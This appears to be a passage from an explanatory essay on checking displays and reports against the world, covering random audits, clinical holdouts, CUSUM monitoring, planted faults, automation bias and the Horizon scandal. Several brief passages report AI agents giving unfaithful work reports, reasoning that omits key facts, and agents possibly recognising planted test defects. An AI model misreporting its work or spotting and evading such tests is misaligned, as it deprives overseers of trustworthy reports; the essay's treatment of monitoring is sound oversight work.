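*Lie to Me* points out that even accurate reasoning can be hard to monitor if it leaves out something important. If an agent writes "I couldn't open the file" in its reasoning and then reports that it read the file, the reasoning is strong evidence that the report is wrong, but reasoning that never mentions the file is much weaker evidence that the report is right.

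How much a model can leave out depends partly on how much it can do without writing anything down. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) measured this using more than 30,000 questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take a person just over three minutes. The question length that models can handle at that success rate has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecast, which is very uncertain, is that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. Longer tasks still tend to require written steps, which gives a monitor more to read.

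Customers often can't read a model's reasoning in full. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit a step that would have revealed a problem, and customers can't check it against the original.

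## How can a display be tested against the world?

A probe can't detect that a website crashed after the agent last looked at it. To test a display, people need evidence from outside the system, and it isn't always obvious which evidence that is. They can work it out for each figure on the screen:

1. Trace the figure back to its origin, through every program, record and person that handles it.
2. Mark every point where the automated system supplies its own input or decides what the input will be.
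3. Find a measurement that doesn't pass through any of the marked points.

The lender's dashboard, for example, showed a 5% error rate, which was 30 defaults divided by 600 loans. The defaults come from repayment records, which depend on the borrowers. The 600 loans are the ones the software approved, so that figure depends on the software. Checking the repayment records more carefully would not help, because they are already correct. The lender needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the direct way to find out is to lend to some of them.

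| Figure on the display | Origin | Where the system supplies its own input | Measurement that avoids that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five jars in stock | Deliveries and sales | Today's figure starts from yesterday's | A count of the shelf |
| Ship's position | Last satellite fix, compass and speed log | Each calculated position starts from the one before | A Loran-C fix or a depth reading |
| 5% error rate | Defaults and loans | The software chose who got a loan | Repayments by applicants approved at random |
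| "The fix is live" | The agent's message | The agent wrote it | A visit to the site from another computer |

The new measurement's inputs need tracing too, because it may share one with the display, as the autopilot's reckoning did on the *Royal Majesty*. Tracing also assumes that people know how the equipment works. A diagram of the ship's bridge could include the receiver's external alarm without showing that nobody had connected it, which only a test would reveal.

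### Random audits

An auditor can pick entries at random and check each one against the world. How many does it take? Let p be the share of entries that are wrong. One random entry is right with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of finding nothing when the share of errors is p, then:

- (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05)
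- n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction in the last line because ln(1 − p) is negative. If 1% of entries are wrong, n must be at least 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor has to check 299 entries.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An audit of 299 entries that finds no errors is good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, but not that all of them are right. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, about three out of four such audits would still find no errors.

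Many of these faults are much more common than that. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of coding agents' work reports. At that rate, an auditor who checks seven reports has a 95% chance of finding at least one with an unfaithful claim. In two of the retail studies, 65% of stock records were wrong, so checking three products is enough for the same chance of finding an error.

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 598 entries instead of 299. If the auditor checks "the fix is live" against a log that contains the same false statement, they will miss the error however many entries they sample.

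The sample also has to come from all the cases, and a system's own records often leave some out. An auditor who picks loans at random from the lender's accounts will never pick a refused applicant. An audit can also check only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened to the hospital's flagged patients without the extra treatment.

### What a holdout can identify

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of cases on which nobody acts on the system's output. In the hospital example, 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated, and the hospital couldn't tell whether the treatment was working or the software was poor. Suppose the hospital now hides the flags from all staff for a random tenth of its patients, while the software still calculates them. About 20 of the 200 flagged patients will be in the holdout.

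| Flagged patients who deteriorate | Staff see the flag | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| If the software is good and the treatment works | 36 of 180 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| If the software is poor and the treatment does nothing | 36 of 180 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The left-hand column is the same in both cases, but the right-hand column isn't. Because chance alone decided who was held out, the difference between the groups (30 percentage points in the first case) estimates the effect of showing staff the flags. A real hospital would want a sample larger than twenty patients. In the first case, withholding the flags also causes about six patients to deteriorate who would otherwise have stayed well.

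In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) stress that held-out patients can still have any treatment their doctor thinks they need. The holdout therefore shows the patients' risk under ordinary care without the software, not their risk without any treatment.

The lender can do something similar by approving a random 40 of the 400 applicants its software refused. About 30 of them would repay, which suggests the software is turning away about 300 good customers. The other ten would default, which costs the lender money and leaves those borrowers with debts they can't pay.

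A holdout also gives developers clean data for retraining, because the model hasn't influenced those patients' care. For that purpose it has to be large enough to train a good model, but every patient in it goes without a score. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) express the trade-off as a formula. If n of N patients are held out, k₁ is the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on the holdout, then:

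- total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

In this invented example, we measure harm by how many of 10,000 patients deteriorate. Without a score, 10% do. With a score, the share is 6% plus 4/n, where n is the size of the holdout, so it falls as the holdout grows.

| Patients held out | Held-out patients who deteriorate | Rate among the rest | Others who deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 990 | 1,000 |
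| 200 | 20 | 8% | 784 | 804 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.4% | 576 | 676 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 6.08% | 304 | 804 |

A model trained on 100 patients is no better than having no score, while a holdout of 5,000 leaves half the patients without a model that would have helped them. The best holdout size here is 1,000. A real hospital would have to estimate k₂(n), for instance from how quickly the model's error falls with more training data.

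Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared the extra harm caused by an imperfect score when using a holdout, never updating the model, and retraining it on patients whose care it had influenced. With a holdout, and more frequent updates in larger populations, the total extra harm grows no faster than the population size to the power of 2/3. A population 1,000 times larger would then have about 100 times the extra harm, or a tenth as much per patient. With either of the other approaches, the extra harm per patient doesn't shrink as the population grows. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that harm is proportional to the squared error of the scores, so it is better evidence that holdouts reduce the extra harm per patient in larger populations than it is for the exact rate.

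A holdout can also become contaminated. Doctors who use a score for long enough may learn which patients it rates as high-risk and treat similar patients in the holdout the same way. The two groups would look more alike, so the software would seem to make less difference than it does. One remedy is to assign held-out patients to different staff.

### When withholding a score is unethical

Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. One, Scotland's SPARRA, predicts each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. It recalculates the scores monthly, and family doctors can look at them. The score is one of many things a doctor considers, and any harm from not having it is likely to be small and slow to appear. Chislett and colleagues therefore think scores could be withheld for a holdout group of patients, possibly even without asking each one for consent.

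The Epic Sepsis Model updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a prompt response to its alert could save the patient's life. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding the model's scores from a holdout group a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. The patients are already too ill to volunteer.

However, a sepsis model that has become inaccurate is dangerous too. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that where withholding a score does more harm, a bad score generally does more harm as well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues put more weight on the harm from bad scores. They argue that it is often unethical not to use a holdout, because the alternatives leave everyone with worse predictions, but they make an exception for settings where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

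Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by uncertainty about which option is better. Once a hospital knows that a score helps its patients, it loses that justification. The uncertainty is greatest when the software is new, so a trial is easiest to defend then. A hospital system can also introduce the software at different sites in a random order, so that every site eventually gets it. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial of this type in Welsh primary care.

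Asking for volunteers solves some of the ethical problems but weakens the test, since volunteers differ from other people. Holding out whole hospitals or districts at random gives every patient in one place the same care and keeps staff from applying what they learn from the scores to held-out patients. But people in some places then get worse care than people elsewhere, and a few hospitals may not represent the country. Hospitals could avoid holdouts by recording every action that followed from a score and correcting for it, though Chislett and colleagues doubt that current health records are good enough.

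### A test with random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) presents a test of whether predictions influence outcomes in a particular setting, for use before anyone deploys a model there. The test gives people predictions chosen by a coin toss, whereas in a holdout, staff see no prediction.

Researchers give each case a random "yes" or "no" as its prediction, let people act on it, and record what happens. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the "yes" and "no" groups by more than chance would explain. The predictions have to be random because a good model flags patients who were already more likely to deteriorate, so flagged and unflagged patients would have different outcomes even if nobody looked at the flags.

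If a share α₀ of cases have the outcome after a "no" and a share α₁ after a "yes", Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as:

- N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²]/[2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The 3.841 is the value the test statistic must reach for significance at the 5% level. If the shares are 10% and 20%, the formula gives 98 cases per group. For 10% and 12% it gives 1,881, and halving that difference, to 10% and 11%, roughly quadruples the sample to 7,220 per group.

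The formula underestimates how many cases are needed, though. At the sample size it gives, a typical result would land exactly on the threshold, so a real difference of the assumed size would pass the test only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, researchers need about twice as many cases.

For any fixed number of cases, some effects will be too small to find, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call these situations "regions of indistinguishability". They tried the test on simulated effects and on real data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended clothes on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.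 Because a position on a page isn't a prediction about the shopper, this example shows how the statistics behave on real data but provides little evidence about whether predictions influence shoppers.

The test can also miss a large effect. Suppose a "high-risk" label helps half the patients, because they get extra treatment, and harms the other half just as much, because the treatment doesn't suit them. The two groups being compared then have the same average outcome, and the test detects no effect. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out performativity, though a positive one is still informative.

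People also have to take the random predictions as seriously as real ones, so this kind of test is harder to justify ethically than a holdout. A random "low risk" score may mislead a doctor who could have used her own judgement if she had seen no score. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that such tests may be unethical or too expensive in some fields. They suggest that if the effects in those fields are also subtle, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless another method can detect them.

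### Monitoring when staff act on predictions

Hospitals that can't use a holdout or random predictions can monitor the model on patients who received only standard care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. However, these patients are not a random sample, and who is in this group changes with how much doctors trust the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, work out when this approach is safe.

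In an invented example, a model divides 1,000 patients into 500 with a 10% risk and 500 with a 60% risk, and predicts that only the second group will deteriorate. Doctors at first treat half of the high-risk group, then 90% of it as they come to trust the model more. Then the model goes out of date, and the true risk in the high-risk group falls to 50%.

| | At first | Doctors trust the model more | The model also goes out of date |
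|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low-risk patients | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Untreated high-risk patients | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong predictions among all untreated patients | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| Untreated high-risk patients who deteriorate | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The overall error rate falls sharply in the second column, although the model hasn't changed. In the third column, the model is worse than it was at the start, but the overall error rate is still lower. If doctors lost trust instead, the error rate would rise and the hospital might look for a fault that didn't exist.

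The last row doesn't have this problem, because it compares patients with the same predicted risk. Feng and colleagues call this a conditional measure of performance. The measure stays at 60% when only the doctors' trust changes, but drops when the model goes out of date.

A conditional measure is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also consider other information in the file, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on both that information and predicted risk.

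The second condition allows doctors to use information that isn't in the file, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose doctors can tell which high-risk patients look worst and treat those first, so that only 50% of the untreated ones deteriorate instead of 60%. The 50% figure is too low, but if the gap stays at ten percentage points, a later fall to 40% still reflects a real change. Feng and colleagues simulated cases where the gap changes. In the worst one, doctors changed how they chose patients at the same moment the model went out of date, and the chance of detecting the fault dropped by 30%. They consider such exact timing unlikely. But a change soon afterwards seems plausible, because doctors who notice that a model has become unreliable may well rely more on their own judgement.

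### How the chart raises an alarm

Deterioration is a yes-or-no outcome, so one patient reveals little about whether a 20% risk was right. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small discrepancies until they are too large to be chance. In a simple version, each patient counts as 1 if she deteriorates and 0 if she doesn't, and the software subtracts the predicted risk. Here are ten untreated patients who each had a predicted risk of 20%:

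| Patient | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorates | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome minus prediction | −0.2 each | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Sum, never below zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If the control limit (the value that triggers an alarm) is 2.5, the alarm goes off at the tenth patient. The software doesn't let the sum fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of good results could push it far below zero and delay the alarm when the model later failed.

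Feng and colleagues' more elaborate chart checks for errors in both directions, allows them to vary with predicted risk, and tests every possible start time for the change. The software also updates the control limit as new patients arrive. It simulates many sets of outcomes for them, assuming the model still performs as it did at the start, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulations, such as 10%, would raise an alarm at any time during the monitoring period. A change in the mix of untreated patients therefore moves the limit instead of setting off a false alarm. In a comparison where doctors' trust suddenly increased, a chart of the overall error rate produced far too many false alarms, while the new chart did not.

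The chart needs an initial period in which the model is known to be working normally. If that period is too short, false alarms become more common, and any fault already present becomes part of the baseline.

High trust can also hide a fault. If doctors treated all 500 high-risk patients, there would be no untreated patients in that group whose outcomes could reveal a fault. In the simulations, alarms came later as trust increased when the fault mainly affected high-risk patients, but trust made little difference when the fault also affected low-risk patients.

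Feng and colleagues also replayed the monitoring of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using hospital records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 but didn't identify the cause. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. When the researchers kept retraining the model, the chart raised no alarm and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still only slightly better than guessing. The chart checks whether predicted risks match outcomes, and a model can pass that check while barely distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

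Randomising some treatment decisions fills the gap in the data left when doctors trust a model highly, but it doesn't always reveal the model's failures sooner. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can offer them a follow-up appointment. They compared letting doctors decide freely with randomising, which gave every patient some chance of getting an appointment and some chance of not getting one. Randomising sped up detection when the predictions went wrong for patients with a follow-up, because more patients then had one. It slowed detection when the predictions went wrong for patients without a follow-up, because the doctors' own choices already left plenty of patients without one. A hospital therefore needs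 some idea of where the model is likely to fail before it decides to randomise.

### Planted faults

To find out whether a monitoring system that reports no faults could detect one, people can plant a fault and check whether anyone finds it.

Real weapons are so rare in luggage that airport security officers get little practice at spotting them, so airports use systems that add X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require these systems, and airports also use them to identify officers who miss too many threats.

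If an officer finds 45 of 50 planted threats, her detection rate is 90%. Nobody could calculate this rate from real threats, because nobody knows how many she missed. But the rate only applies to threats that look like the planted ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some of the planted images look unrealistic, because they have visual flaws or show the threat in an implausible place. An officer might learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and would then score better on the test than on real bags.

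Software teams do something similar with synthetic transactions, which are made-up requests with a known correct result. An online shop might place a test order every five minutes and check that it reaches the warehouse. This tests the whole path, but only for that kind of order, so the shop could still be rejecting every customer with a foreign bank card. The team also has to label the test orders to keep them out of the sales figures, and the software may treat labelled orders differently from real ones.

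A planted fault could have exposed several of the failures described earlier. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew could have unplugged the GPS antenna in port and waited for an alarm on the bridge. In Ohio, the support staff could have sent a false reading through the alarm software after the restart, and would have seen that no alarm appeared. For AI agents, a team can hide a few known defects in the files an agent has to review, as Smyth and colleagues did in their experiments. If the agent reports a complete review but misses most of them, the team has a reason to check the rest. This works less well if the agent can recognise the planted defects as a test.

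Planting faults can be risky. A false sepsis alarm could draw a nurse away from a patient who needs her, and a false reading could make an automatic controller do something dangerous. Testers may have to use a copy of such a system or wait for a quiet time, which gives weaker evidence about normal operation.

### Heartbeat signals and data age

The Ohio alarm software lacked a heartbeat, a regular "still working" signal. If the signal stops, a separate timer sets off a warning. If the software had sent a heartbeat every minute, and the timer had allowed three missed signals, the operators would have had a warning by about 14:17, 85 minutes before the support staff learned of the failure.

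The number of missed signals to allow is a compromise. If one signal in a hundred is lost by chance, a timer that reacts to a single loss will give about 14 false warnings a day, and people will soon ignore it. Waiting for three losses in a row reduces that to about one false warning every two years. This assumes the losses are independent, but a brief network fault can easily lose three signals together.

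It also matters which part of the program sends the heartbeat. After the restart in Ohio, a signal that meant only "this program is running" might have continued while no alarms came through. A better heartbeat uses a planted fault. Every minute, the alarm software receives an out-of-bounds test reading, and the timer checks that it responds with a test alarm. The timer should run on separate equipment, or it may fail together with the software, as the cloud providers' status pages did. Even then, a heartbeat only shows that test readings get through, so a broken sensor on a real power line could go unnoticed.

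Old data can look current, so a display should also show how long ago the state behind each figure was last measured, not just when the screen last refreshed. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver calculated a new position continuously, so the time of the latest calculation would always have looked recent. A message reading "Last satellite fix 33 hours ago" would have alerted the officers. In a shop, a sale may have changed a stock record a minute ago, though nobody has counted the shelf for seven months.

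A display can show the age of its data accurately only if every program between the sensor and the screen passes on the original time of measurement. If one of them replaces it with the current time, an old figure looks new. Data age also can't reveal a fresh reading that is wrong, because a stuck sensor can send the same value every second with an accurate time attached.

### Matching the test to the distortion

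These tests check different parts of the path from the world to the display, so a system may need several of them.

| How the display becomes misleading | Test that can expose it | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commanded value appears as a result, as with the valve light | A separate sensor, tested by planting a fault | Extra equipment and time for tests | The sensor may fail later, or in a way nobody tested |
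| A calculated or old value appears as a current measurement | Age of the last real measurement | Every program has to pass on the original time | Fresh readings that are wrong |
| An alarm has stopped working | Heartbeat that uses a test alarm | Separate timer and some false warnings | Faults in sensors that the test signal bypasses |
| The record drifts away from the world, as with the empty shelf | Random audit | 299 checks to find a 1% error rate | Rarer errors, errors the auditor can't recognise, and cases missing from the list |
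| An agent's report is false | Random audit of the result itself, or planted defects | Staff time, and keeping the defects secret | Defects unlike the planted ones |
| Several sources share an error | Tracing each source, then an independent measurement; residual tests only find errors that don't fit the model | Detailed knowledge of the system and often a new sensor | Shared inputs that nobody has documented |
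| Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known | Holdout in which some decisions go against the system | Bad loans, or worse care for some patients | Cases too dangerous to include |
| Acting on predictions changes the outcomes | Holdout or random predictions | Withheld or misleading information | Small effects, effects that cancel out, and staff who apply what they learned from the scores |
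| A model goes out of date while staff act on its predictions | CUSUM chart of a conditional measure | A reliable starting period and records of who got treatment | Groups in which nearly everyone gets treatment, and changes in how doctors choose patients |

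## Why do people and institutions believe a wrong display?

Someone has to decide to run each of these tests, and people seldom test a display that looks normal. Psychologists have studied why for decades, mostly by giving people a computer aid that is usually right and recording what they do when it is wrong.

### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching several gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. The gauges were always right, but a few times the aid failed to announce an event or recommended something the gauges contradicted.

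Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call missing an event an omission error and following wrong advice a commission error, and both count as automation bias.

Airline pilots made the same mistakes in a flight simulator. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed them a false message about an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed it was normal. Afterwards, most of them remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, a little like the *Royal Majesty* officer who reported a buoy he hadn't seen.

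### When the automation stops

People who rely on an aid can also struggle once it stops working. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a car navigation task with five levels of help from a computer program, from none to full automation that people could only watch. Then the program failed, and everyone had to make decisions without it.

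People who had been watching full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They could still answer questions about the basic facts on the screen, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris think this probably happened because people process information less actively when they don't have to use it. Inattention is a weaker explanation, since the people watching had evidently taken in the data.

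*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the automation chose what to do instead of helping people interpret information. For example, a program might recommend closing a valve instead of highlighting an odd pressure reading and leaving the operator to work out a response.

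Researchers dispute whether this happens in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Experienced crews with varied work may stay more involved than students with one simple task.

Skills may also fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

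### Inattention or reasonable trust?

Busy people can miss faults they are able to see because they pay less attention to a computer that has been behaving consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did three flight tasks at once, one of which was to watch a computer that detected engine faults. They noticed 33% of the faults the computer missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. When watching was their only task, constant reliability no longer made them miss more faults.

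Rarely checking a reliable display can be a sensible way to use limited attention. *Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would have checked. If a gauge fails once a year, even an ideal operator will check it rarely and sometimes miss the failure.

It can also be sensible to follow a display that contradicts your own judgement. Suppose a display answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time, a supervisor's own check is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases, this happens:

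| | Supervisor's check is right | Supervisor's check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Display is right | 8,910 | 990 |
| Display is wrong | 90 | 10 |

The display and the supervisor's own check disagree in 1,080 cases, and the display is right in 990 of those, or 92%. She makes 100 mistakes if she always follows the display and 1,000 if she always follows her own check. But an experimenter who studied only the 90 cases in which her check was right and the display was wrong would conclude that, by following the display, she followed bad advice every time. Following the display stops being reasonable if its rare mistakes are very harmful, or if they happen in situations she could learn to recognise.

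Experiments often can't show why a person accepted a wrong answer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened before they accepted a computer's diagnosis of a fault. Some people never opened the readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Others opened them and discounted them, or apparently looked at them without taking them in, and a log of opened readings can't distinguish between these last two groups.

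### Doctors with AI aids

Wrong suggestions affect even radiologists, who examine images for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put breast X-rays into standard diagnostic categories and told them that an AI had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

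| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled images. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own.

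Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) included that comparison in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. Each time, they decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The percentages below are for the X-rays with wrong AI results.

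| Condition | Missed a patient who needed a scan | Ordered an unnecessary scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Here the wrong results clearly caused mistakes, because the same radiologists, working alone, had usually recognised the patients who needed a scan. Only four of the X-rays had a wrong "no scan needed" result, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

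In both experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so they don't show whether an aid does more harm than good. A Swedish trial with over 100,000 women suggests that an aid can help a great deal overall. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI rated them as low risk.

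### What reduces the bias

Training has had mixed results. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience the aid failing, instead of only warning them that it could. Those trainees checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that working in pairs reduced neither. A second person is evidently not much of a safeguard when both people rely on the same aid.

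General training in AI isn't enough to prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who saw only correct advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic cases, while those who saw deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%.

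Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify other parts of the task didn't have that benefit. So an employer who holds staff accountable for speed shouldn't expect them to check the display more carefully. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists ordered more unnecessary scans when they expected the AI's result to be kept permanently on record, possibly because they didn't want the record to show that they had overruled it.

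Changes to the interface can also help. The box around the suspicious area reduced missed patients from 33.0% to 20.7%, still far above 2.7%. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people do something before they could rely on an AI's suggestion, such as giving their own answer first. People accepted wrong suggestions less often than with explanations alone, but they liked these designs least. Explanations alone have often helped less than hoped, as in the apartment-price experiments.

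### How Horizon produced shortfalls

People in these experiments could overrule the computer without consequences, but people who ran British post offices could lose their livelihood or go to prison for disputing their computer system's figures.

The Post Office runs many of its branches through subpostmasters, who are self-employed. From 1999 it introduced an accounting system called Horizon, built by a Fujitsu-owned company. Horizon recorded sales, payments and deliveries of cash, and calculated how much money each branch should have. When subpostmasters counted less than that, the difference appeared as a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded that they repay it. The Post Office treated Horizon's figure as the truth, even though it was inferred and the subpostmasters' count was measured.

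Mr Justice Fraser examined Horizon's faults in a 2019 High Court judgment, *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. One fault came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 when the screen failed to close as it should. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon ended up recording the delivery four times:

- cash according to Horizon = 4 × £8,000 = £32,000
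- cash delivered = £8,000
- apparent shortfall = £24,000

No money was missing. Fujitsu then searched earlier records and found 112 possible cases of the same fault in 88 branches. Staff had already corrected most of these cases.

Another fault, discovered in 2010, affected about 60 branches. In certain circumstances it removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the Post Office's records, so the subpostmaster would believe that the accounts balanced. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, although the Post Office had denied this for years.

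### A figure against a subpostmaster's word

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times about losses he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he had to represent himself. In *Post Office Ltd v Castleton* (2007), the High Court held that he had to prove the branch accounts wrong because he had signed them. It concluded that Horizon had been working properly. He had to pay costs of about £321,000.

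His signature added no independent evidence, because the accounts he signed contained Horizon's figures. Subpostmasters repaid shortfalls to keep their branches, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. These repayments and pleas seemed to confirm the figures, but they weren't independent evidence either, because the figures had caused them. Many subpostmasters also said helpline staff told them nobody else had such problems, so they couldn't see the pattern.

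Most of Horizon's accounts were right, which made the wrong ones more believable. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to disputed cases. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 branches produce 120,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one out of every 2,000. The software is right 99.95% of the time but creates 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 40 shortfalls, which are real, 60% of the shortfalls that reach investigators are false.

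Investigators had no such percentage, because a false shortfall that a subpostmaster repaid went into the records as a real loss. But they could have looked for other evidence that money was missing. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself, so it was judging complaints about its own system.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

Fraser found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls on many occasions, and that the version of Horizon used until 2010 was "not remotely robust". In *Hamilton and others v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions. Horizon's reliability had been essential to those 39 cases, and the Post Office had failed to investigate it properly or disclose known problems. The court held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by leaving defendants to show that no loss had occurred. It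 upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's reliability was not essential to them. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Williams was satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted. Only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction,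 and some 236 went to prison.

Automation bias alone therefore can't explain the Horizon case. It may explain why a manager who has never heard of a bug honestly trusts the figures, but not why one who knows of bugs still calls the data accurate. The phrase "should have known" could apply to either manager.

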